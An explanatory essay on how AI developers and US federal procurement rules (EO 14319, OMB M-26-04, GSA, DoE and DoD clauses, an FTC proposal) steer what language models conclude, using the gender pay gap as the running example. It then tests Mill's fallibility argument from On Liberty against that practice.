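# Mill's fallibility argument and training AI systems to avoid disfavored conclusions

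## How developers and governments steer what an AI model concludes

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, deliberately shape how the models answer questions on which people disagree. Since 2025 the US government has also set conditions on the answers of the models it buys. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong, and that people lose their understanding of even true beliefs when nobody may contest them. Does his argument apply to training a model toward or away from a particular conclusion, and does it matter whether a developer chooses to do so or a government demands it?

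Steering means any deliberate step that makes a model more or less likely to state a given conclusion. Every choice in building a model affects its answers, but most of those effects are unplanned and do not count as steering. A disfavored conclusion is a claim about facts or values that a developer or government does not want a model to reach or state, whether the claim is true, false or undecided.

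### From training text to output filter

Economists disagree, for example, about how much of the pay gap between women and men comes from discrimination. Women who work full time in the United States earn less on average than men who do, and economists hardly dispute the size of that raw difference. They do dispute the difference that remains after adjusting for occupation, hours and experience. They also dispute the adjustments, since discrimination may be part of the reason women and men end up in different occupations. An AI model can conclude that discrimination explains most of the gap or little of it, and each conclusion has opponents who would like to keep it out of the model's answers.

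The first opportunity to steer a model's conclusions is the choice of training text. Engineers collect an enormous body of web pages, books and other writing, then adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, until it assigns a high probability to whatever word comes next. Developers use automatic filters to remove junk and unsafe pages, and they repeat the sources they trust. A collection heavy in economics journals produces answers about regressions and residuals by default, while one heavy in opinion columns produces different answers. Dropping every paper that attributes the pay gap mainly to hours and occupation would make the model less likely to give that explanation, but probably wouldn't eliminate it, because critics of those papers quote them at length.

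A model trained only to predict text will continue the pay-gap question in any style that fits, such as a blog post or the next item in an exam. Post-training, the set of stages that follows, turns it into a model that answers questions. Developers usually begin with example answers. People, or often another model, write a question and a good reply, and training makes similar replies more likely. Much of the steering at this stage comes from the format of the examples. If the example replies on wages, rents and immigration all open with the remark that economists disagree, the model will tend to open that way on the pay gap too, even if nobody wrote an example about it.

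Ratings come next, and here a little mathematics helps. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater, either a person or another AI model, picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

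P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A attributes most of the pay gap to occupation and hours, answer B attributes most of it to discrimination, and raters pick A seven times in ten. The scores r(A) and r(B) then differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Developers train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting from the original model. At the optimum of this trade-off, the odds of A against B are the original odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). If the model gave the two answers equally often at the start and β is 1, it will give A seven times in ten, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds become (7/3) to the tenth power, about 4,800 to 1. A 70% majority among raters can thus become near-unanimity in the model without anyone deciding that B is wrong. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so this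 figure shows how far the effect could go and is not a forecast.

Developers define "better" for raters in documents that range from confidential guidelines to published charters. In training, human raters can apply a written rule, an AI grader can compare answers with it, or its text can become training material. A rule requiring the main positions on any contested economic question, with the evidence for each, would push the model away from A and B as they stand and toward an answer that contains both.

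Once the model is in service, whoever deploys it can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message, often where the user cannot see them. A company selling personnel software might add a line forbidding any speculation about the causes of pay differences. Adding or removing that line takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights. Many products also use retrieval, which fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so the choice of library steers the answer too. Finally, a separate program called an output filter can check the finished answer and replace it with a stock message, so even a good answer about the pay gap may never reach the user.

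US officials have listed similar methods. In its memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, includes training, system prompts and content filters among the things a government buyer may ask about. The June 2026 draft of a federal contract clause also listed ways that ideological content can enter an AI system. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, these included the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), retrieval, system prompts and other configuration choices.

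Some ways of steering a model are easier for outsiders to inspect than others. A company can easily publish a system prompt or a written rule, although readers cannot tell from the rule alone how strongly training enforced it. Ratings consist of many thousands of small choices, and an outsider who obtained all of them would still have to work out their combined effect. A government that wants to know how a vendor has steered a model can therefore ask for documents or test the model's answers, and the US rules use both methods.

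### Refusing, hedging, giving both sides, asserting the opposite

Steering a model away from a conclusion can produce quite different answers. Suppose a developer does not want its model to say that discrimination explains most of the pay gap. The crudest outcome is that the model refuses to discuss the topic. The user learns nothing about the pay gap, but knows that something is off limits and can look elsewhere.

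Hedging is harder to notice. The model replies that the issue is complex and involves many factors, gives no figures, and makes no claim that anyone could check. Every sentence may be true, but a reader who did not know that economists have estimates could easily conclude that none exist.

A model can also give both sides, with the best evidence for each and some indication of where they disagree. On the pay gap, this may well be the most accurate answer available, because researchers disagree about how to interpret the remainder. When the evidence points one way, the same layout creates false balance by presenting two sides as equally supported when they are not. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the form of the answer unless they already know the evidence.

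The model can instead state the opposite flatly, claiming that discrimination explains almost nothing. This looks like any other confident answer, with no gap that would prompt a user to check.

An output filter mostly produces refusals, because it works by withholding text. A system prompt can produce any of the four outcomes, at least while it is in place. Training can too, and it leaves no instruction for anyone to find. Users are least likely to detect steering when the model plainly asserts the opposite of the disfavored conclusion, and this kind of steering can come from the stages that are hardest for outsiders to inspect.

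### Conclusions are not instructions

Developers also leave material out of training data for reasons that have little to do with opinions. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

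The same method of selecting training text could reduce the material on one side of the pay-gap debate, but Moonshot removed a different kind of material. A working method for breaking into a computer is dangerous because it is correct, and a developer who withholds it is judging what users might do with it, without claiming that it is false. Somebody who steers a model away from a conclusion about the pay gap is judging what users ought to think, usually because they believe that the conclusion is mistaken or that people would be worse off for believing it.

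The line between factual claims and instructions is sometimes unclear. "This widely used program has a flaw in its login code" is a factual claim, but it also gives a skilled attacker most of what they need to exploit the flaw. Still, most cases fall clearly on one side, and the dispute over Mill concerns conclusions. In the Moonshot figures, the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor after the removal. This suggests that leaving out text of either kind makes a model less able to produce such material but doesn't reliably prevent it.

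### What two developers have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI (October 2026) explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that faithfulness is the foundation, and that it had removed much of the older, more detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. For contested questions, the relevant values are mainly honesty and human agency. The 2025 editions explicitly instructed models, by default, to take an objective point of view, describe significant positions fairly, give more room to those with better evidence, and pursue no agenda of their own.

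Anthropic's equivalent is a long document that it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version compares its model, Claude, to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves a deeply divided public. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its own views on hot-button issues to itself. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will not like it.

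Both sets of rules seem to call for stating the raw pay gap as a fact and presenting its causes as disputed. Both also face the difficulty that somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. In practice, the company decides in training, and the model extends the pattern to cases that nobody at the company considered.

### Executive Order 14319

The first of the US rules is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It governs federal purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to ideological agendas. Agency heads may procure only large language models whose developers followed two requirements, called the Unbiased AI Principles.

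The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants factual information or analysis. The model must give priority to objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history, and must acknowledge uncertainty when the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts.

The order's second principle is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and may not slant their answers toward ideological dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user asked for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

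DEI is the only ideology that the order names. In the context of AI, the White House says, the term covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how the races and sexes appear in outputs, and discriminating by race or sex. It also covers incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Researchers have offered unconscious bias as one explanation for the pay gap, so the list could apply to answers to ordinary questions about that gap. The White House gives three examples. One image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. Another model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

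Because the second principle exempts visible judgments, a user who asks for a socialist or libertarian reading of the pay gap may have one. The order also directs OMB to let vendors meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Read literally, the ban on encoding judgments covers only hidden ones. The sentence before the ban, which requires neutral and nonpartisan tools, contains no such exemption, and the order does not explain how to reconcile the two.

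Each new federal contract for a language model must require compliance with the two principles. If the vendor fails to comply and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency may terminate the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. Agencies must also revise existing contracts where practicable. OMB had 120 days to issue guidance that accounted for technical limitations, gave vendors latitude in how they comply, and made appropriate exceptions for national security systems.

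### What vendors must disclose under M-26-04

OMB issued the guidance as memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the deadline. It repeats the two principles almost word for word. The main difference is that OMB left "such as DEI" out of the sentence on dogmas.

Most of the memorandum concerns paperwork. An agency seeking to buy a language model must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. The agency must also ask for resources for end users, such as tutorials or developer guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an inbox. Large developers tend to have most of this already.

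An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, can ask for more. The longer list comes close to an inventory of steering. It includes:

- actions in training that affect the factual accuracy of outputs
- system prompts, particularly those on how to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that filters restrict
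- the results and methods of the vendor's own tests for bias
- any changes that a reseller or other intermediary has made to the developer's model
- any modification made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government

The final item would cover changes made to comply with China's content rules, European law or the law of a US state. Agencies should avoid requesting sensitive technical data such as model weights, but they should mark the relevant disclosures as material to eligibility and payment. This gives them grounds to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

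The memorandum's exceptions are fairly wide. It does not cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Agencies need not impose the requirements on models they obtain under a free, open-source license, but they should still check such models against the principles before use. The requirements also do not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration. OMB notes that the relevance of the two principles varies by use, and that truth-seeking, for example, will probably be more relevant than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

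Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, including a process for their staff to report violations. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless the OMB director decides otherwise. Executive Order 14319 has no end date.

The wording of the principles changed when agencies had to turn them into contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter dated May 8, attaches a clause under which neutrality depends on the model's default behavior. Unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective, the model's responses must not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint. The president's order forbids developers to encode judgments intentionally, while the Energy clause makes the contractor answerable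 for how the model behaves, regardless of intent. The clause's operative paragraph on default behavior makes an exception only for what a user requests, not for judgments the vendor has disclosed.

The Department of Energy's clause requires contractors to test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. A tester sends the model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as arguing that discrimination does or does not explain the pay gap, and compares the replies. The aim is even-handedness, meaning equal help, depth and quality for both sides. If the department finds a material failure, it can issue a written notice and set a period for correction. After that it may withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. For now, the clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which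 outside organizations run the national laboratories.

### The GSA clause, from March to October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, wrote the contract language with the broadest reach. Its clause went through two drafts, and the passages on bias changed more than once.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on March 6. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that an AI system followed the Unbiased AI Principles. Like the president's order, the draft named DEI as an example of a dogma. It barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in outputs, but omitted the order's exemption for judgments that the user requested or could readily see. The government could test a system at any time against its own benchmarks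 and keep those benchmarks secret. The draft also prohibited a system from refusing to produce an output or an analysis because of the contractor's discretionary policies, although GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model.

GSA published a second draft on June 17 that dropped the rule on refusals and the mention of DEI but was stricter on bias. Jenner & Block pointed out that GSA had deleted the words "commercial efforts", so that contractors had to "ensure" compliance, and had added the list of routes by which ideological content might enter. Contractors gained some protection in return. According to an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would have to give a contractor specific written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the contractor owed any decommissioning costs. The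 government would also have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand its finding, and could not demand source code, weights or trade secrets.

More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, a report for the trade publication FedScoop, Will (2026) described complaints that the term "unbiased AI principles" was too vague. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected that companies that only resell or host somebody else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. The software company Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

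GSA released the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules at once and complete the formal rulemaking later. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product with a language model as a material feature, and government data passes through that model. A contractor's purely internal use is exempt.

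The final clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when answering factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty. The government keeps its right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses.

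| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Duty to "ensure" compliance with both principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological content | Ban on encoding partisan judgments, with DEI as the named example of a dogma | Ban without the mention of DEI, plus a list of routes | No ban |
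| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | At any time, with disclosure if the results lead to adverse action | Right to automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor resolves the problem | Until the contractor resolves the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | A cap set by the contracting officer, after notice and a chance to fix | At most 25% of the affected order |

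Will (2026) reported in a follow-up, *‘Hallelujah’*, that GSA had deleted the passage listing the "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but that contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods tied to them on request. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change but said GSA's options were limited because the president's order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. In an answer about the pay gap, it might mean an unrequested lecture on sexism, or it might mean any mention of discrimination. In practice, which meaning applies will depend on how the government designs its tests.

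### The Pentagon's templates and the FTC's proposal

On October 20, 2026, a day after the GSA clause took effect, the Department of Defense's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued a memorandum reminding the military's buyers that compliance with the order and with M-26-04 is mandatory. The memorandum gave them three templates. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), one is a form on which the office that needs the model selects the disclosures it wants, another provides standard language telling vendors what documentation to submit, and the third is contract text. Each part of the department may adapt the templates to the context and risk of a purchase. The memorandum kept the vocabulary of "Unbiased AI Principles" that GSA had largely deleted three weeks earlier, so a company that sells the same model to the military and through GSA may face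 two differently worded obligations.

All of these rules bind the government as a customer, but a second executive order, number 14365 of December 2025, went beyond procurement. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, until March 11, 2026 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*). Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state has since revised. The original act targeted discrimination by automated systems, and the administration worried that a developer might have to falsify a model's outputs to even out results between groups.

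The FTC missed the deadline by nearly four months. On July 1, 2026, it released a nine-page proposal. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved it 2-0. The FTC bases its argument on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. People who ask an AI system a question expect it to pursue the objective they asked for, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward another objective, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them. A state law that compels such steering would require what federal law forbids, and federal law prevails in such a conflict. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) applied this argument to Colorado, whose law appeared to the FTC to push companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. It described such a law as "impliedly preempted"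 to the extent of the conflict.

Disclosure plays much the same role here as in Executive Order 14319. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, a company can reduce its liability by clearly disclosing its steering, provided the notice is prominent enough to change what consumers expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The proposal would still extend federal scrutiny of steering from models the government buys to those anyone in the country uses. A policy statement can also influence companies well before the FTC brings a case.

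Critics disagree about what the FTC's proposed statement would do. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls its theory of deception fairly aggressive but finds no meaningful argument in it for freeing companies from state AI laws, the task the president had set. EFF (2026) urged the FTC in a comment to withdraw the statement, objecting that it would violate the First Amendment by making the agency an arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency lacks the power to displace state laws that Congress has left standing. The statement was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 31, 2026.

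## Mill's arguments about fallibility and dead dogma

Under the federal rules, somebody has to decide which of a model's conclusions are accurate and which are ideology. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers what could entitle anyone to decide such questions for other people. He was writing about governments, churches and respectable opinion, and whether his reasoning extends to training a model is a separate question. His argument has several parts, and critics have weakened some more than others.

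In *On Liberty*, Mill begins by arguing that silencing an opinion harms more than the person who holds it. He thought it amounted to "robbing the human race", including people not yet born, and that those who reject the opinion lose even more than those who hold it. He then considers three cases: the opinion is true, it is false, or it is partly true. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, points out that these cases are meant to be exhaustive. If suppression is a mistake in all three, an authority can know that it should not suppress an opinion even if it does not know which case applies.

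### The fallibility argument

Suppose a government forbids anyone to publish the claim that discrimination explains most of the pay gap, because its officials are sure that the claim is false. Pomona College's *Mill on Freedom of Expression* (2023), a set of course notes, reduces Mill's case against such officials to a short argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. An authority may suppress an opinion only if it has good reason to be confident that the opinion is false.
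2. It has good reason for that confidence only if other people are completely free to contradict and refute it.
3. Suppressing the opinion takes that freedom away.
4. Therefore no authority is ever justified in suppressing an opinion.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending the ban must reject one of them. Premise 3 is hard to dispute because it is close to a definition of suppression. Premise 2 matters most to the argument because it makes an authority's right to be confident depend on the freedom of its critics.

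Mill begins his support for premise 2 by asking why human beliefs are as sensible as they are, given that most people are poor judges of most questions and the eminent men of every past generation held opinions that later generations rejected. His answer is that people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. They need both, since somebody has to argue about what an experience shows. In *On Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, Larvor argues that the whole chapter assumes people are both fallible and corrigible. On this reading, Mill only has to claim that free discussion offers the best hope of correcting errors, not that it always leads to the truth.

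People therefore have reason to trust a belief because it has survived criticism. Mill's example was Newton's physics, about as secure a theory as anyone had in 1859. If nobody had been allowed to question it, he wrote, people could not have been as sure of it as they were. Physicists kept questioning it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually replaced it as the best account of gravity.

Mill called the censor's mistake the assumption of infallibility, by which he meant deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. A person can be completely convinced that discrimination explains little of the pay gap, and argue for that view every day, without assuming infallibility in this sense.

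Mill thought that wise and well-meaning people make this mistake too. His most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the most enlightened man of his age. Marcus Aurelius persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion was false and would dissolve society. Mill's Victorian readers believed the same of atheism. He suggested that they should not punish atheists unless they were sure they were wiser than Marcus Aurelius.

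Mill also rejected the comforting idea that truth always survives persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Martin Luther, and the authorities put it down every time. He thought the only advantage of a true opinion is that somebody will probably rediscover it, perhaps centuries later.

### Acting on a belief and forbidding its refutation

Mill raised the obvious objection himself. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. They have to act on their best judgment, knowing that it may be wrong, and the objection holds that banning a dangerous falsehood is no different. If fallibility is a reason against the ban, it seems to be a reason against doing anything at all.

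Mill replied that the ban assumes "very much more". Critics of a bad tax can show that it is bad, and a later government can repeal it, but a ban on criticizing the tax removes the means of discovering the mistake. Presuming that an opinion is true because it has survived every attempt to refute it differs greatly from assuming its truth in order to prevent those attempts.

A small calculation shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose the officials are 80% sure that discrimination explains little of the pay gap. Suppose that if they are wrong, ten years of open argument would expose the error with a probability of 75%, and, to keep things simple, that nobody could produce a convincing refutation of a correct view. If ten years of open argument pass without a refutation, the probability that the officials are right becomes

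0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

Their confidence can reasonably rise from 80% to 94%. Suppose they impose the ban instead. Ten years will again pass without a published refutation, but this would happen whether they were right or wrong, so the lack of one isn't evidence that they are right, and their confidence should stay at 80% at best. Real controversies seldom end in a clean refutation, and the numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

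### Why knowledge is not enough for a censor

The officials might listen for ten years and then impose the ban. The philosopher David Lewis imagined an Inquisitor who follows Mill's advice exactly. He debates the heretics with an open mind, remains unconvinced, concludes that he may now act on his opinion, and burns them at the stake.

Joshi's *The Censor's Burden* discusses an answer by the philosopher Nishi Shah. On Shah's reading of Mill, being justified in a belief includes being disposed to revise it when new evidence arrives. The Inquisitor burns his opponents, which shows that he lacks this disposition, so he was never justified in the belief. This reading is probably close to what Mill meant, but it depends on an unusual view of justification. Most philosophers would say that whether the Inquisitor's belief is justified depends only on the evidence he has now.

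Joshi grants the Inquisitor that point and much more. Joshi's censor reasons well, has no significant biases, and has all the evidence anyone could reasonably expect at the time. The public, by contrast, may be gullible. The censor's only weaknesses are not knowing everything and sometimes being mistaken about what they know.

Even so, Joshi argues, knowing that an opinion is false is not enough to justify suppressing it, because new evidence can destroy knowledge. This holds even though officials who know that discrimination explains little of the pay gap also know that any evidence against this view is misleading. Someone who knows that they are meeting a friend at a restaurant tonight has reason enough to get into the car, but not to switch off their phone so that no change of plan can reach them. Acting on a belief requires less justification than refusing to hear anything more about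 it. A fallible person has to allow for new evidence because what they know and what they merely think they know look the same to them. Only a being that never confused the two could safely shut out new evidence, and Joshi offers this as one way to understand what Mill meant by assuming infallibility.

The censor's grounds for confidence also weaken over time. Suppose the officials have overwhelming evidence on the first day of the ban. Twenty years later, somebody may have found good evidence against them and kept quiet about it. Fewer people will have looked for any, because researchers build careers on work they can publish and discuss. Everyone, including the officials, is then reasoning from a biased sample and has reason to suspect it. In the earlier calculation, the officials' confidence would drift below 80%. Joshi applies this to Mill's own example of Newton's physics. If censors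 had protected it from 1859 onward, people today would have less reason to believe it than people had then.

A censor who wanted a lasting ban would therefore have to predict that no important evidence will ever turn up. Joshi cites Philip Tetlock's studies of forecasting, in which even experts struggled to predict complex social and political systems. The better forecasters tended to be humble and open-minded and to think in probabilities, which would make them unlikely to favor such a ban.

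The censor also has to be right that the forbidden evidence is likely to mislead many people and unlikely to teach many people something useful. A reader of a flawed paper on pay might notice that its data support a different, true conclusion, and the ban would prevent that too. Joshi suggests that milder remedies are often available. Experts can warn people in advance that a misleading study is circulating, much as a physicist can tell a friend to ignore an email announcing a new theory of time.

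Joshi's conclusion is weaker than Mill's and easier to defend. Censorship can be right when the stakes are enormous and the claim is trivial, and the censor's burden is lighter where the effects are local or one side knows far more than the other. A mystery-novel club may forbid talk of quantum physics without slowing progress in physics, and a parent may cut short a five-year-old's argument against eating vegetables. Joshi also defines censorship by its intent, so a journal editor who rejects a paper to placate an advertiser is a censor, while one who rejects it for poor quality is not. The burden is heaviest on complex empirical questions that bear on public policy, such as the causes of the pay gap.

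### One hundred claims at 95% confidence

Authorities rarely suppress just one opinion. Imagine officials with a list of 100 claims who are 95% sure that each is false, and suppose that 95% is an accurate measure of their reliability. Suppose too that the claims are independent, so that a mistake about one makes a mistake about another no more likely. The officials should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 of the claims to be true. Their chance of being right about the whole list is

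0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%, roughly one in 170. To have even odds of suppressing no truths at all, they would need to be 99.3% sure of each claim.

The 0.6% figure assumes that the judgments are independent, but the expected number of errors is five either way. If the officials had derived all 100 judgments from a single theory, they might be all right or all wrong, but on average they would still suppress five truths.

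They cannot correct the list themselves because they do not know which five claims are true. If critics have a 75% chance of exposing each error, as assumed earlier, they would expose nearly four of the five on average under open argument and none under a ban.

This may not show that the ban is irrational. The philosopher Richard Arneson used a similar list in *soy-Milquetoast (?)* (2009), an online seminar thread started by a participant called Nat!!. Arneson imagined believing each of 100 claims while being sure that at least ten would turn out to be false, and could not see a general argument against censorship in this. Another participant, DB, compared the censor to an author who admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes but does not withdraw any particular sentence. DB argued that officials with clear and convincing evidence that an opinion will cause serious harm could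 act on that evidence without supposing themselves infallible.

That seems right but incomplete. The example shows that the ban does harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit. If removing a falsehood brings a benefit b and losing a truth does harm c, the officials gain 95b and lose 5c, so the ban does more good than harm as long as c is less than 19 times b. Mill would have objected that false opinions have value too. A more practical difficulty is that the officials have no good way to check the 95% figure when their critics are silent. If their real reliability is 80%, the list contains twenty truths, and the ban does more good than harm only if c is less than four times b.

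### Suppressing an opinion without calling it false

The officials in these examples all believe that the opinions they suppress are false, but many censors don't. James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer, made one of the best-known early attacks on Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). In a passage of the 1874 edition that Joshi quotes, Stephen observed that an opinion "may be suppressed because it is true", or because its truth is doubtful and discussing it seems undesirable. He wrote that in such cases there is obviously no assumption of infallibility.

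A wartime government that keeps a troopship's sailing date out of the newspapers does so because the date is correct. If this suppression is justified, premise 1 of the fallibility argument is false as stated.

Mill had considered something similar fourteen years earlier, when he discussed people who defend a belief as useful and leave its truth aside. He replied that they have only shifted their assumption of infallibility from the belief's truth to its usefulness, because "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion" and needs open discussion just as much. He added that people cannot discuss a belief's usefulness properly while one side is forbidden to argue about its truth, since its truth is part of its usefulness.

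Modern readers have defended Mill in different ways. Alexander Brown's *On behalf of J. S. Mill's 'Assumption of Infallibility' Argument* (2010) defends the argument directly and, according to a summary by the blogger thiagovscoelho in *Assumption of infallibility* (2022), distinguishes two forms of the assumption. People make a first-order assumption when they silence an opinion because they feel sure that it is false, and a second-order assumption when they silence it because they feel sure that they have a right to, for example because suppression would be useful or because a majority voted for it. Brown's definition would cover a government that stops a misanthropic inventor from broadcasting a household recipe for nerve gas, and it therefore answers Stephen. But almost everyone would stop the inventor, so if doing so counts as an assumption of infallibility, the label no longer shows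 that an act is wrong.

A harder case is a law that forbids Holocaust denial but lets people argue freely about whether the ban is useful, which is the belief on which the government acts. The blogger objects that Brown conceded the essential part of Mill's reply by accepting that people can judge the ban without being free to debate the opinion itself. If Mill was right that an opinion's truth is part of its usefulness, critics of the law cannot make their full case, because they cannot argue that the banned opinion is true.

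Piers Norris Turner, as Joshi reports him, replies that censors do something only an infallible being would be justified in doing, even if they don't think themselves infallible. This answers Stephen's remark about what censors believe, but a defender of Mill must still show that nothing short of infallibility could justify censorship. In a later essay, *The Arguments of On Liberty* (2020), Turner places less weight on the point. He compares Mill's defense of free discussion to his defense of free trade. Society may in principle interfere with both, because both can harm people, but on balance it does better to leave them alone. Discussion also educates its participants. On this reading, Mill and Stephen disagree mainly about the balance of harms and benefits.

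Macleod's reading offers another way to see Stephen's cases. On this reading, Mill thought each human practice has an aim and a set of rules that serve it, as the rules of medicine serve health. The chapter sets out the rules for discussion, which aims at knowledge, but it does not prove that knowledge outweighs everything else. Macleod notes that even if experiments on human beings were useful for knowledge, it would not follow that anyone should permit them. When knowledge conflicts with safety or privacy, the conflict has to be settled by what promotes happiness, and exceptions are possible. Mill would not have allowed the press to publish even true accusations about people's private conduct. Stephen's troopship case might be a similar exception, although Mill never worked out how much weight knowledge should have.

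Joshi cites Daniel Jacobson for the view that Mill was an absolutist about free speech. Jacobson rejects the comparison with free trade and argues that Mill treated the expression of opinion as a right, so no authority may silence an opinion for being false, immoral or even harmful. The right still rests ultimately on human welfare. People tend to conform, and to notice evidence that confirms what they already think, so their beliefs are not justified unless dissenters can speak. Deciding case by case which opinions are too harmful, as Stephen wanted, would leave the decision to the same biased people.

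These readings cannot all be correct, though Mill's text gives some support to each. The fallibility argument can survive Stephen's objection if it is modified. Haworth (2007), in *On Mill, Infallibility, and Freedom of Expression*, similarly concludes that the claim about infallibility is open to many objections but that its core anti-authoritarian idea withstands them. Premise 1 should probably refer to whatever belief the authority acts on, whether that is "this opinion is false" or "this opinion is harmful". The argument then applies wherever the ban also stops people from testing that belief. It hardly applies to the troopship, since anyone can debate wartime secrecy without knowing the date. It does apply to the pay gap, because whether people are worse off for believing that discrimination explains most of the gap depends heavily on whether that belief is true, and the ban prevents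 anyone from arguing that it is.

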